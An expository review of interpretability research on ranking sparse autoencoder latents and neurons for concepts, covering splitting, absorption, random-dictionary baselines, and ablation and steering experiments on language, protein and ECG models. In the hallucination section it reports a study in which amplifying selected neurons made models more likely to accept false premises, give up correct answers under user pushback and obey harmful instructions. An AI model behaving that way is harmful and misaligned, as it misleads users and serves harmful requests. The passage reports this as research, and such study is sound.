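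## What rankings of sparse autoencoder latents have found

A sparse autoencoder replaces the largely arbitrary axes of a layer's output with learned directions, and researchers hoped that each concept would get its own direction. If that worked, the top latent in a ranking for a concept would nearly always score well above the rest.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A researcher runs a model on a large amount of text, saves the activations of one layer, and trains the autoencoder to reproduce them. For each activation vector x, the autoencoder computes the latents a and then a reconstruction x̂:

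a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

Each column of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the usual loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ,

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes active latents. Top-K autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, setting the rest to zero. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, and training uses no concept labels.

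The penalty gives some reason to expect one latent per concept. Suppose French text adds a vector of length 2 to the activations, and every column of W₂ has length 1. One latent that points along this vector can reproduce it with an activation of 2. Two latents that point 45 degrees to either side of it would need activations of 1.41 each, or 2.83 in total. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 41% higher with two latents. Since latents can outnumber dimensions, even each concept in superposition could have its own latent.

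### Splitting and absorption

The same penalty can favor latents that don't match the concept a researcher has in mind. In splitting, several narrower latents divide a concept. For example, an autoencoder might have one latent for French legal text and another for all other French. Only one is active on each French passage, so the penalty is no higher than for a single French latent. The reconstruction is better if the two kinds of French have different activations. If each kind makes up half of the French passages, each latent has an AUROC of 0.75 for French. French is then a union of concepts, as with the sports neurons, except that the autoencoder's training produced the union.

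In absorption, a general latent stays at zero on some inputs where a more specific latent fires. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a vector u and "London" by a perpendicular vector v, both of length 1, so that the word "London" has the activation u + v. With one latent for each vector, the penalty on "London" is 1 + 1 = 2. If the London latent instead points along u + v, it can reproduce the whole activation alone, with a value of 1.41. The L latent then has to be zero on "London". It can be if it reads the direction u − v, which gives 1 on other words that start with L and 1 − 1 = 0 on "London".

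Absorption can make a concept look more concentrated in a ranking than it is. Suppose the L latent fires on 80% of the words that start with L and on nothing else, and twenty latents for particular words each cover another 1%. The L latent has an AUROC of 0.90, and each of the twenty has 0.505. The plot would show one high score and then a drop almost to chance, although the twenty latents together cover all the L words that the L latent misses.

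### Detecting a split from the jump in F1

Chanin and colleagues introduced a test for splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained k-sparse probes to predict a word's first letter from the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a split whenever adding one more latent to the probe raised F1 by more than a chosen threshold. F1 jumped between one latent and two for the letter L but hardly changed for N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders, which have fewer latents active at a time.

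The test works best when a concept splits into a few large parts. If it splits into n equal parts and none of the latents has false positives, a probe on k of them has a recall of k/n and

F1 = 2k / (n + k).

With two parts, F1 jumps from 0.67 to 1.00. With ten, F1 first rises from 0.18 to 0.33, then in smaller and smaller steps. With a hundred, no step is larger than 0.02, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss the split. The full curve up to a large k is therefore more informative than a list of jumps.

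A jump in F1 can also occur without a split. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that a single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates all its examples from all others. If three equal groups of examples lie along a line, with the concept in the middle, any latent that fires on the middle group also fires on one of the outer groups, so its F1 can't exceed 0.67. But if two latents face in opposite directions, only the middle group activates both, and a probe on the pair has an F1 of 1.00. A concept split into two halves produces the same jump. Recall distinguishes the two cases, because each latent in this example fires on every example of the concept, while each part of a split concept has a recall well below 1.

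To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues used a k-sparse probe to find the main latents for a letter. They then looked for words on which those latents stayed at zero and another latent activated instead. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that the replacement must have a component along the direction of a linear probe for the letter, which excludes latents that just happen to be active. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption, but *Feature Hedging* argues that correlated features cause narrow autoencoders to fail too.

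### One latent against many

Sparse probing is now a standard way to evaluate autoencoders and is one of the tests in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the test trains k-sparse probes to predict attributes such as language or profession on five data sets. Higher accuracy at small k means that concepts correspond to small numbers of latents. *Feature Hedging* mainly uses the accuracy of the best single latent (k = 1).

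Accuracy at k = 1 may be low either because the information is spread over several latents or because the autoencoder lost it, since reconstructions are never perfect. Telling these apart requires a probe on all the latents and another on the original activations. If both probes do well, the information is in the latents but not in any single one.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, made this comparison in a model that predicts how proteins fold. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active at a time, and tried to predict the local shape of the protein at each amino acid. In the trunk, the part of the model that processes the protein's sequence, they obtained these scores:

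| | F1 for helix | F1 for strand |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Probe on the original activations | 0.85 | 0.82 |

A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the F1 of the probe on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore kept nearly all the accessible information, but the best latent for strand held only part of it. In the diffusion module, which generates the atomic coordinates, a probe on all the latents recovered only about 82%, so a low score for a single latent there could partly reflect information the autoencoder lost.

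The comparison favors the single latents, because Jedryszek and colleagues chose each best latent on the same data they used to score it, but scored the probes on proteins left out of the probes' training. The best latents for helix and strand still scored lower than the probes, which makes that result more convincing. For some rare concepts, the best latent beat the probe. To check these cases, they shifted the labels along each protein and repeated the search, and the best latent for the shifted labels scored nearly as high.

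The same autoencoders had much better latents for amino acid identity. On average, the best latent for an amino acid had an F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.36 for the best coordinate of the original activations. In the middle of the trunk, one latent for cysteine reached about 0.99. So some concepts nearly have their own latent, while others in the same layer do not.

Incomplete labels can also make a good unit score poorly. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored the helix probe against SwissProt, a database that labels only the regions biologists have studied experimentally, the probe's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41. About 90% of its apparent false positives were helices that nobody had labelled. A ranking based on such labels would underrate every latent that detects helices.

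### Latents as inputs for probes

If each concept had its own latent, latents should be especially useful when labelled examples are scarce, because finding one good latent would take fewer examples than fitting thousands of weights. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, picked the k latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes in the training examples, and trained a probe on those k latents.

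Average AUROC on the test examples rose with k, the number of latents used, so a single latent was generally not enough. This is partly due to the tasks, since there is little reason to expect a language model to have one direction for front-page headlines.

Kantamneni and colleagues then compared these probes with five methods that use the original activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with the latent probes among the options and once without. Latent probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not raise the average when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, the researchers compared one latent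 probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage for the latent probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose which autoencoders to use partly by their average test AUROC. This could only have helped the latents, so it can't explain why, on average, they did not make these concepts easier for a probe to learn than the original activations did. The finding doesn't show that good latents are absent.

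One of their experiments shows how adding latents can make a probe worse. They tested whether probes for the phrase "living room" would still work when the language of the test sentences changed. They took the eight latents with the largest mean difference on the original data and asked a language model to rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. The top description was "mentions of living rooms", and the bottom one concerned objects and materials in scientific experiments. On the changed sentences, a probe on the top latent alone had an AUROC 0.024 higher than a probe on all eight. Some of the other latents probably responded to things that accompanied the phrase in the original data.

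### Latents against coordinates of the residual stream

Several studies compare the best latent with the best unit of the original model. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the autoencoder has 8,192 latents, about 128 of them active at a time. In the last layer, the best latent had an average AUROC of 0.88 over 16 diagnoses, compared with 0.78 for the best residual-stream dimension. For abnormal intervals in the heartbeat, the averages were 0.90 and 0.83.

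Duan and colleagues call these scores held-out, but the examples were held out only from training the autoencoder. They chose the best latent and the best dimension for each diagnosis on the full test set, then reported scores on the same set. Their confidence intervals treat the chosen unit as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing it. Reusing the test set probably inflated the scores only slightly, because the study had roughly 15,000 recordings for its analyses. If 500 of those had a given diagnosis, the best of 8,192 latents unrelated to it would score only about 0.55.

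Averages hide large differences between diagnoses, which are clearer when the best latent is set beside a probe on all the latents.

| Diagnosis | Best residual-stream dimension | Best latent | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heartbeat (sinus bradycardia) | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.891 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Inferior infarct | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.875 |

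Left bundle branch block is fairly concentrated in this autoencoder, but left ventricular hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart muscle, is not. Under the normal approximation, the best latent for each diagnosis has about three quarters of the squared separation of all the latents together for left bundle branch block, and about a sixth for left ventricular hypertrophy.

The advantage over residual-stream dimensions also depends on the layer. In the first layer, Duan and colleagues' figures for diagnoses average 0.73 for latents and 0.74 for dimensions, even though there were more than ten times as many latents to choose from. This conflicts with their statement that the best latent scores higher on diagnoses in every layer.

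*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials, in which experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. Shen ran the criteria through Llama 3.1 8B, chose the best unit for each attribute on half of the trials, and computed its F1 on the other half. Shen compared the latents of an autoencoder with the dimensions of the layer it was trained on, replacing negative values with zero. A further control was a random dictionary with as many directions as the autoencoder, drawn at random instead of learned.

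| Units | Number of units | Mean F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 65,536 | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random directions | 65,536 | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Residual-stream dimensions | 4,096 | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

Training the autoencoder clearly helped, but 109 of the 167 attributes still had no latent with an F1 above 0.5. Some of these failures may be due to the small sample. An attribute that appears in 2% of trials has about ten positive examples in each half, so the search could easily pick the wrong latent even if a good one exists.

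Shen calls the residual-stream dimensions neurons, but these axes are arbitrary, so they are easy to outperform. The comparison doesn't show whether an autoencoder finds better directions than the model's own MLP neurons.

### Latents against MLP neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the latents of eight transcoders with the MLP neurons of the same models, keeping only the most strongly active neurons at each token. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reproducing one set of activations. On the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, the neurons did as well as the transcoder or better in every model.

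The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues had probed for. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 more word pairs. The transcoders did better again, but the best neurons still had a mean AUROC of 0.988, which seems to leave little room for improvement.

They then looked at which text in a large collection of web pages activated each chosen unit most strongly. For 75.6% of the pairs, the transcoder latent's strongest activation was on the pair itself, compared with close to 0% for neurons. The chosen neurons could separate a pair from the other examples in the test, but responded more strongly to other text.

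This is compatible with a high AUROC because any one word pair is rare. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed with equal spread for the pair and for other tokens, then at an AUROC of 0.988 one possible threshold catches 94.5% of the pair's occurrences and 5.5% of all other tokens. If the pair ends at one token in 100,000, about 5,500 other tokens pass the threshold for every occurrence of the pair. Checking a unit's strongest activations is useful alongside a score, although it samples only the top of the unit's range.

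Transcoders may do no better than neurons on most tasks because many of their latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a copy if its input and output directions both nearly matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the models they studied, copies were a minority of latents but accounted for over half of all latent activations. The remaining latents include the ones for word pairs.

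Superposition can also interfere with neurons most on word pairs, since there are far more pairs than neurons. A larger Gemma 4 model has many more neurons because it divides its MLP blocks into separate experts. In that model, the chosen neuron activated most strongly on the pair in 20.1% of cases.

### Sharing between concepts

An autoencoder can also be judged by how rarely its latents respond to several concepts, which a ranking for a single concept can't show. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech and measured how many appeared in all four lists. The overlap was about 38% in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and lower still in one with 65,000.

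Ranking by average activation probably overstates the sharing, because a unit that is strongly active on every token will appear in every list even if its activation doesn't differ between concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how far apart a unit's activations are for different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For parts of speech, the average rose from 0.34 in the residual stream to 0.54 and 0.60 in the two autoencoders. But they gave the maximum score to any unit that activated for only one concept, so even a latent that fired only once would score 1. This raises the average for large, sparse dictionaries whether or not their latents represent anything.

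### Larger dictionaries

The best latent in a larger dictionary will tend to score higher, even on data that wasn't used to select it, because there are more candidates to choose from. The same is true of the best neuron in a larger layer.

A random dictionary of the same size is a better control than giving every method the same number of candidates, because it removes the training but keeps all the candidates. If Duan and colleagues had searched a random 768 of their 8,192 latents, to match the 768 residual-stream dimensions, they would have left out more than nine tenths of the dictionary. A concept with exactly one good latent would then usually appear to have none.

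Some latents can also be dead, meaning that they hardly ever fire, which leaves fewer usable latents than the total suggests. In *CADENCE*, 21% of the 8,192 latents were dead. With 32,768 latents, 70% were dead, and the number that responded selectively to a single diagnosis fell slightly, from 459 to 440. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that the number of latents mattered little for their probes. Adding latents provides more candidates but also causes more splitting, which lowers each latent's recall, so the best score doesn't necessarily rise.

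### Random dictionaries and untrained models

Shen's random directions detected 19 attributes with an F1 above 0.5. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a concept's direction has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the best of 65,536 random directions should have a cosine of about 0.067, and the best of 4,096 about 0.057. If the classes are 10 standard deviations apart along the concept's direction and the noise is equal in all directions, these cosines give d′ values of 0.67 and 0.57, or AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.66.

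Under these assumptions, sixteen times as many candidates helps only a little. The gap between random directions and residual-stream dimensions in Shen's results is larger, so it probably has other causes. He kept the 24 largest activations at each token for the random directions but only the two largest for the dimensions. In the documents for one of his prediction tasks, only 96 dimensions were active neither too rarely nor too often to be useful to a probe, compared with 38,115 random directions. The random dictionary is therefore a fairer baseline for the autoencoder than the dimensions are.

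Random directions come closer to matching latents when many are combined. In predicting whether a clinical trial would be completed, a probe on 162 latents was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a probe on 162 random directions, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.9. The two sets were therefore about equally predictive, although the latents were much better at detecting single attributes. Good accuracy from a large set of latents is not evidence that each one represents a concept.

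Some random directions appear to have a meaning. Shen had a language model name each unit in these probes, then asked a second model to use the name to identify the passages that activate the unit most. The names passed this test for 46% of latents and 20% of random directions. When the test also included passages that activate the unit only weakly, the names passed for 25% of latents and 4% of random directions. A description that fits a unit's strongest activations is therefore weaker evidence of meaning than it seems.

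Comparison with a random dictionary shows only what training the autoencoder adds. To measure what training the language model adds, a researcher has to train an autoencoder on the activations of an untrained model, because that autoencoder's latents may separate French passages from English ones by their tokens alone, as an untrained model's neurons can.

An autoencoder's latents depend on its random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer with different starting values and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a match, and most of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only about 22,000 (2%) had a match. The top-ranked latent for a concept in one run may therefore have no counterpart in another, so a claim that the model has a single direction for the concept should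 rest on rankings from more than one training run.

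## Whether the model uses the units that rank highest

A ranking shows how well a researcher could predict the concept from each unit, but not whether the model uses that unit. Antverg and Belinkov make this distinction between encoded and used information. Testing whether the model uses a unit requires an experiment that changes the unit while the model runs.

### Prediction without use, and use without prediction

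A unit's AUROC depends only on its activations, but its effect on the output also depends on its outgoing weights and the layers that follow. If a neuron perfectly separates French text from other text and a researcher sets its outgoing weights to zero, its AUROC is still 1, but it can no longer affect the output. In a real model, later layers may be insensitive to the direction the neuron writes to, or the neuron may respond to something that other units have already determined.

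A unit the model relies on can also rank last. In the earlier example of two correlated units, subtracting 0.9 × B from A raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95, although B's own AUROC was 0.5. A model that makes this subtraction relies on B, and holding B constant would undo the gain.

### Changing the units

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation so that it no longer depends on the input. Researchers usually fix it at zero or at the unit's mean, and the two can give different results. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on French text and 5 on everything else. Setting it to zero removes the difference of 1, which carries the information, but also removes a constant 5 that later layers receive on every input, so the model may get worse at everything. Setting it to its mean, which is 5.5 if half the text is French, removes only the difference. For a neuron that is at 4 on French and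 0 elsewhere, the mean may be the worse choice, because on the same text it is 2, a value the neuron never takes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods in networks that classify small images and found that using the mean did more damage.

A researcher can also raise or lower the units' activations to push the output toward or away from the concept. A change in the predicted direction is better evidence that the model uses those units than a drop in performance, because damage can worsen a model's output in many ways but rarely causes a specific change such as a switch to French.

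Any large enough change will affect the output, so each result needs a comparison with many random sets that have the same number of units in each layer. Matching the size of the change as well makes the comparison better. A neuron adds its activation times its outgoing weights to the residual stream, so if the top-ranked neurons have larger activations than most, zeroing them changes the stream more than zeroing a random set does. Measuring the effect on text without the concept helps show whether the damage is general.

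### One unit, then all of them together

If removing the top unit changes nothing, the model may not use it, or other units may compensate for its loss. Suppose ten neurons each have an activation of 1 on French and 0 on other text, and the model treats a passage as French when their sum exceeds 4.5. Removing any one of them has no effect, and neither does removing five. Removing a sixth lowers the sum to 4, and the model no longer treats any passage as French.

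The table lists the main outcomes. An effect counts as large only if it clearly exceeds the effect of matched random sets.

| Top unit removed | Top ten removed together | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Hardly any larger | The model relies mainly on the top unit |
| Little effect | Large effect | The model relies on several of the ten |
| Little effect | Little effect | The model doesn't use them, or has further backups |

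When the model relies on several of the ten units, they may be copies of one another or may each supply different information. Removing one unit loses very little whether the ten are copies or have independent errors, so the researcher has to distinguish the two cases using the k-sparse curve and the correlations within each class. If removing all ten together has little effect, the researcher can remove the top 100 units and then the top 1,000. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) argues that removing single units reveals almost nothing about how a group works together, and it removes units both from the top of a list down and from the bottom up.

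Morcos and colleagues found signs that networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step, keep backup copies of information. They trained some of these networks on random labels, which can be learned only by memorizing. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share switched off by dropout, and then accuracy fell quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a network needs only enough copies of each piece of information to survive dropout.

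In language models, Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons for facts about people one at a time and saw almost no effect, which fits either explanation. Wilam removed thousands of top neurons together and usually saw a larger effect than from removing random sets.

### Selective units in image networks

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether the most selective units matter most. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for ten categories of small image (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. For each unit they took its mean activation on its preferred class, μ₁, and its mean on all the other classes, μ₂, and computed

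selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

They then zeroed the unit and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so zeroing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than other units. Using mutual information in place of selectivity gave similar results.

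Neither measure accounts for how strongly a unit activates. A unit that averages 0.01 on one class and 0 on the rest has a selectivity of 1, but removing it will change almost nothing. The loss over all images is also a poor test for a specialized unit. If removing a unit left a network unable to recognize one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that some units were important for particular classes. Units were also more specialized in this way than random directions, but only slightly more important overall.

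Another possible reason for the low correlations is backup, where other units compensate for the one removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that other researchers confirmed the result for single units, but found evidence that selectivity is beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. So Morcos and colleagues showed that selectivity is a poor guide to the damage from removing one unit, but networks may still use selective units.

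### Concepts that return after retraining

Lo and colleagues trained three small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations, ranked the neurons for location names, and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, F1 on the labelling task fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining the pruned model on the same task for two epochs (passes through the training data) brought F1 back to 0.915. The neurons most responsive to locations were in the last layers before pruning and mostly in the middle layers after retraining. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

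This result suggests that further training may bring back a deleted concept, which matters to anyone who hopes to remove a dangerous one. It is weaker evidence that other neurons held the concept all along, because DistilBERT may have learned it again. The retraining used labelled examples of locations, and the models had originally needed only three epochs to learn the task.

In DistilGPT2, another of the three models, pruning the half of the neurons ranked highest for locations lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half as a control lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Performance depended less on the top-ranked half than on a random half, so the ranking didn't identify the neurons that mattered most for the task. Lo and colleagues instead interpret the smaller drop as confirmation that they removed important features.

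### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim that a very small set of neurons both predicts hallucinations (plausible but false answers) and influences behaviour. They asked six language models questions from TriviaQA, ten times per question, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output, divided by the length of that output, and averaged this over the tokens that state the answer. They then trained a probe with an L1 penalty on the contributions of all the neurons, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of these among its 348,160 neurons.

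Probes on these neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on new TriviaQA answers, 14 to 20 points more than probes on the same number of random neurons. They usually did better on other questions too, including questions about things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on the questions about nonexistent things, where its probes were 43% accurate with the selected neurons and 51% with random ones.

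Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured what they call over-compliance. They tested whether the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor. For each increase of 1 in the factor, it rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and about 2.4 in the larger ones. They conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply.

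They used random neurons as a control for prediction but report none for the scaling. This is a serious gap, because a damaged model might also abandon correct answers or fail to notice false premises. Damage is a less plausible explanation for the lower compliance they found when they suppressed the neurons, but without a random control we can't tell how much of either effect is specific to these neurons.

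### Medical hallucination

Vankadaru and colleagues included random sets of neurons in both parts of *Readable but Not Controllable*. They gave three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and one general model (Llama 3.1 8B) about 21,000 questions each from four medical data sets. They recorded neuron activations just before the model answered, and ranked the neurons by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones. They trained linear probes on the top k neurons of a layer and on random sets of k neurons, and reported the layer with the best score.

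| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Data set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two did equally well by about 300. Selection bias isn't a concern with so many questions, since the best of 14,336 useless neurons would score only about 0.52. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed and redundant. The top neurons also changed with the ranking method. When the researchers ranked neurons by contribution to the layer's output instead of by activation, detection scores hardly changed, but the two top-50 lists shared between one and four neurons.

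Random sets of neurons could do well even if only a few neurons predicted wrong answers within a data set, because many neurons probably respond to differences in format and wording between data sets. Those differences could help predict errors, since the models answered 2% to 7% of the questions wrong in one data set and 29% to 75% in another. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a detector that uses only the data set a question came from, ranking questions by that set's error rate, calculated from the counts that Vankadaru and colleagues report. For PMC-LLaMA, this detector does almost as well as the probe.

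Probes trained and tested on a single data set avoid this problem. On the two sets of exam questions, they scored only 0.58 to 0.61 for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, but 0.79 and 0.86 for Llama, so Llama's activations do help predict its errors. Comparing selected units with random ones within each data set would better show how widely that information is spread.

Vankadaru and colleagues changed activations in one layer and measured the effect on held-out questions. They changed selected neurons, moved activations along their direction of greatest variation, or moved them along the difference between the class means. The average change in the output was 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions didn't make correct answers reliably more or less likely. None of the 16 comparisons, one for each model and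 data set, was significant after correction for multiple tests, though some included fewer than 50 wrong answers.

These results rule out a large advantage for the selected neurons in this setup. They are weaker evidence that the models don't use the neurons, because no intervention in the comparison had much effect. Other layers may supply the same information. If the neurons mostly distinguish question formats, there was also little reason to expect changing them to correct the answers.

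### Where the two hallucination studies differ

The two studies' prediction results are compatible. Gao and colleagues used small sets, such as the 35 or so neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and selected neurons also beat random ones at that size in the medical models. They didn't test whether a few hundred random neurons would do as well. Their result shows that a small set can predict fairly accurately, but not that the information is concentrated there.

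Gao and colleagues changed neurons across many layers and report an effect on compliance, while Vankadaru and colleagues changed one layer and found no reliable effect on factual accuracy. Both findings could be right, since they concern different behaviours. A direct test would change the H-Neurons and matched random sets in the same model and measure both compliance and factual accuracy.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did part of this. They repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with slightly different rules for labelling answers. They then measured accuracy after setting the chosen neurons to zero or doubling them. The last column gives their random baseline, which is apparently the accuracy after treating random neurons from the same layers the same way.

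| | Unchanged | Set to zero | Doubled | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ (7 neurons) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues' significance test compares zeroing the neurons with no change, not with the random baseline, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random ones. In Gemma, random neurons account for 1.4 points of the 2.4-point drop in accuracy, and in MedGemma, accuracy changed more with random neurons than with the selected ones. If the selected neurons drive hallucination, zeroing them should also make answers more accurate, but accuracy fell both when Cavus and colleagues zeroed the neurons and when they doubled them.

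The checks on the selection itself are more convincing. Of the 22 neurons chosen in Gemma across three data sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets, and a probe with an L2 penalty ranked at most a quarter of the chosen neurons among its own top ones. The L1 probe seems to have picked a few representatives from groups of similar neurons. Removing only those would leave the rest of each group in place, which could be one reason the effects were so small, so the next experiment should remove whole groups.

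### Effects on a probe and on the output

Some researchers measure an intervention by its effect on a probe, which can greatly overstate its effect on behaviour. Harada and Hamada compared the two effects using the neurons they had identified for the Big Five personality traits. They gave Llama 3 8B a questionnaire item and asked it to name the trait the item describes. To change the answer from one trait to another, they raised the top 30% of neurons for the new trait to their 99th percentile and lowered those for the original trait to their 1st.

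Changing the highest-ranked neurons in layer 16 switched a linear probe's prediction to the intended trait in more than 80% of trials for some traits, but the success rate for the model's own answer was close to zero. Changing the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, about 138,000 per trait, raised that rate to roughly 50% for the best trait, extraversion. Attempts to produce other traits often produced extraversion instead. The model generated only a single label in this experiment, so the results don't show whether these neurons affect the personality it displays when it writes freely.

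The large effect on the probe is not very surprising. Harada and Hamada chose neurons that were more active on items about a trait, and the probe learned to recognize the same items from the activations. Increasing those neurons' activity therefore moves the activations in much the same direction that the probe measures. The model's answer is a better test of whether the model uses these neurons, but they don't report how changing randomly chosen sets of neurons affects it, and changing 30% of the neurons would probably disturb the answer whichever ones they chose.

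### Activations outside the normal range

A common objection to all these experiments is that they put the model into states it never reaches on real text, so they may tell us little about how it normally works. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically. Gao and colleagues suggest that these unusual states also explain some of their irregular results. For example, as they amplified the H-Neurons, Gemma 3 4B gave up correct answers more often at first and then less often.

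Even when each unit stays within its own range, the combination of values can be unrealistic. Harada and Hamada used percentiles of observed activations, but with 12 items per trait, the 99th percentile is close to the highest value on any of them. Different neurons reach their highest values on different items, so a real item is unlikely to bring thousands of them near their highest values at once. Copying the values of all the selected units from one real passage into another, for example from a French passage into an English one, is more natural.

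The objection mainly weakens claims that an intervention had an effect, since damage to the model could be the cause. The best way to address it is to change random sets of units by the same amount, because this also pushes the model into unusual states. It also helps to start with small changes, check that the effect grows steadily as they get larger, and confirm that performance on unrelated text stays the same.

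Backup makes the problem harder to avoid. In the example of ten French neurons and a threshold of 4.5, raising one neuron to its normal French value of 1 on an English passage doesn't change the output. To change the output through that neuron alone, the researcher would have to raise it above 4.5, far above any value it reaches on real text. Raising five of the neurons to 1 also changes the output, and it keeps each neuron in its normal range. But the other five remain at 0, and real text would never produce that combination if the ten are exact copies.
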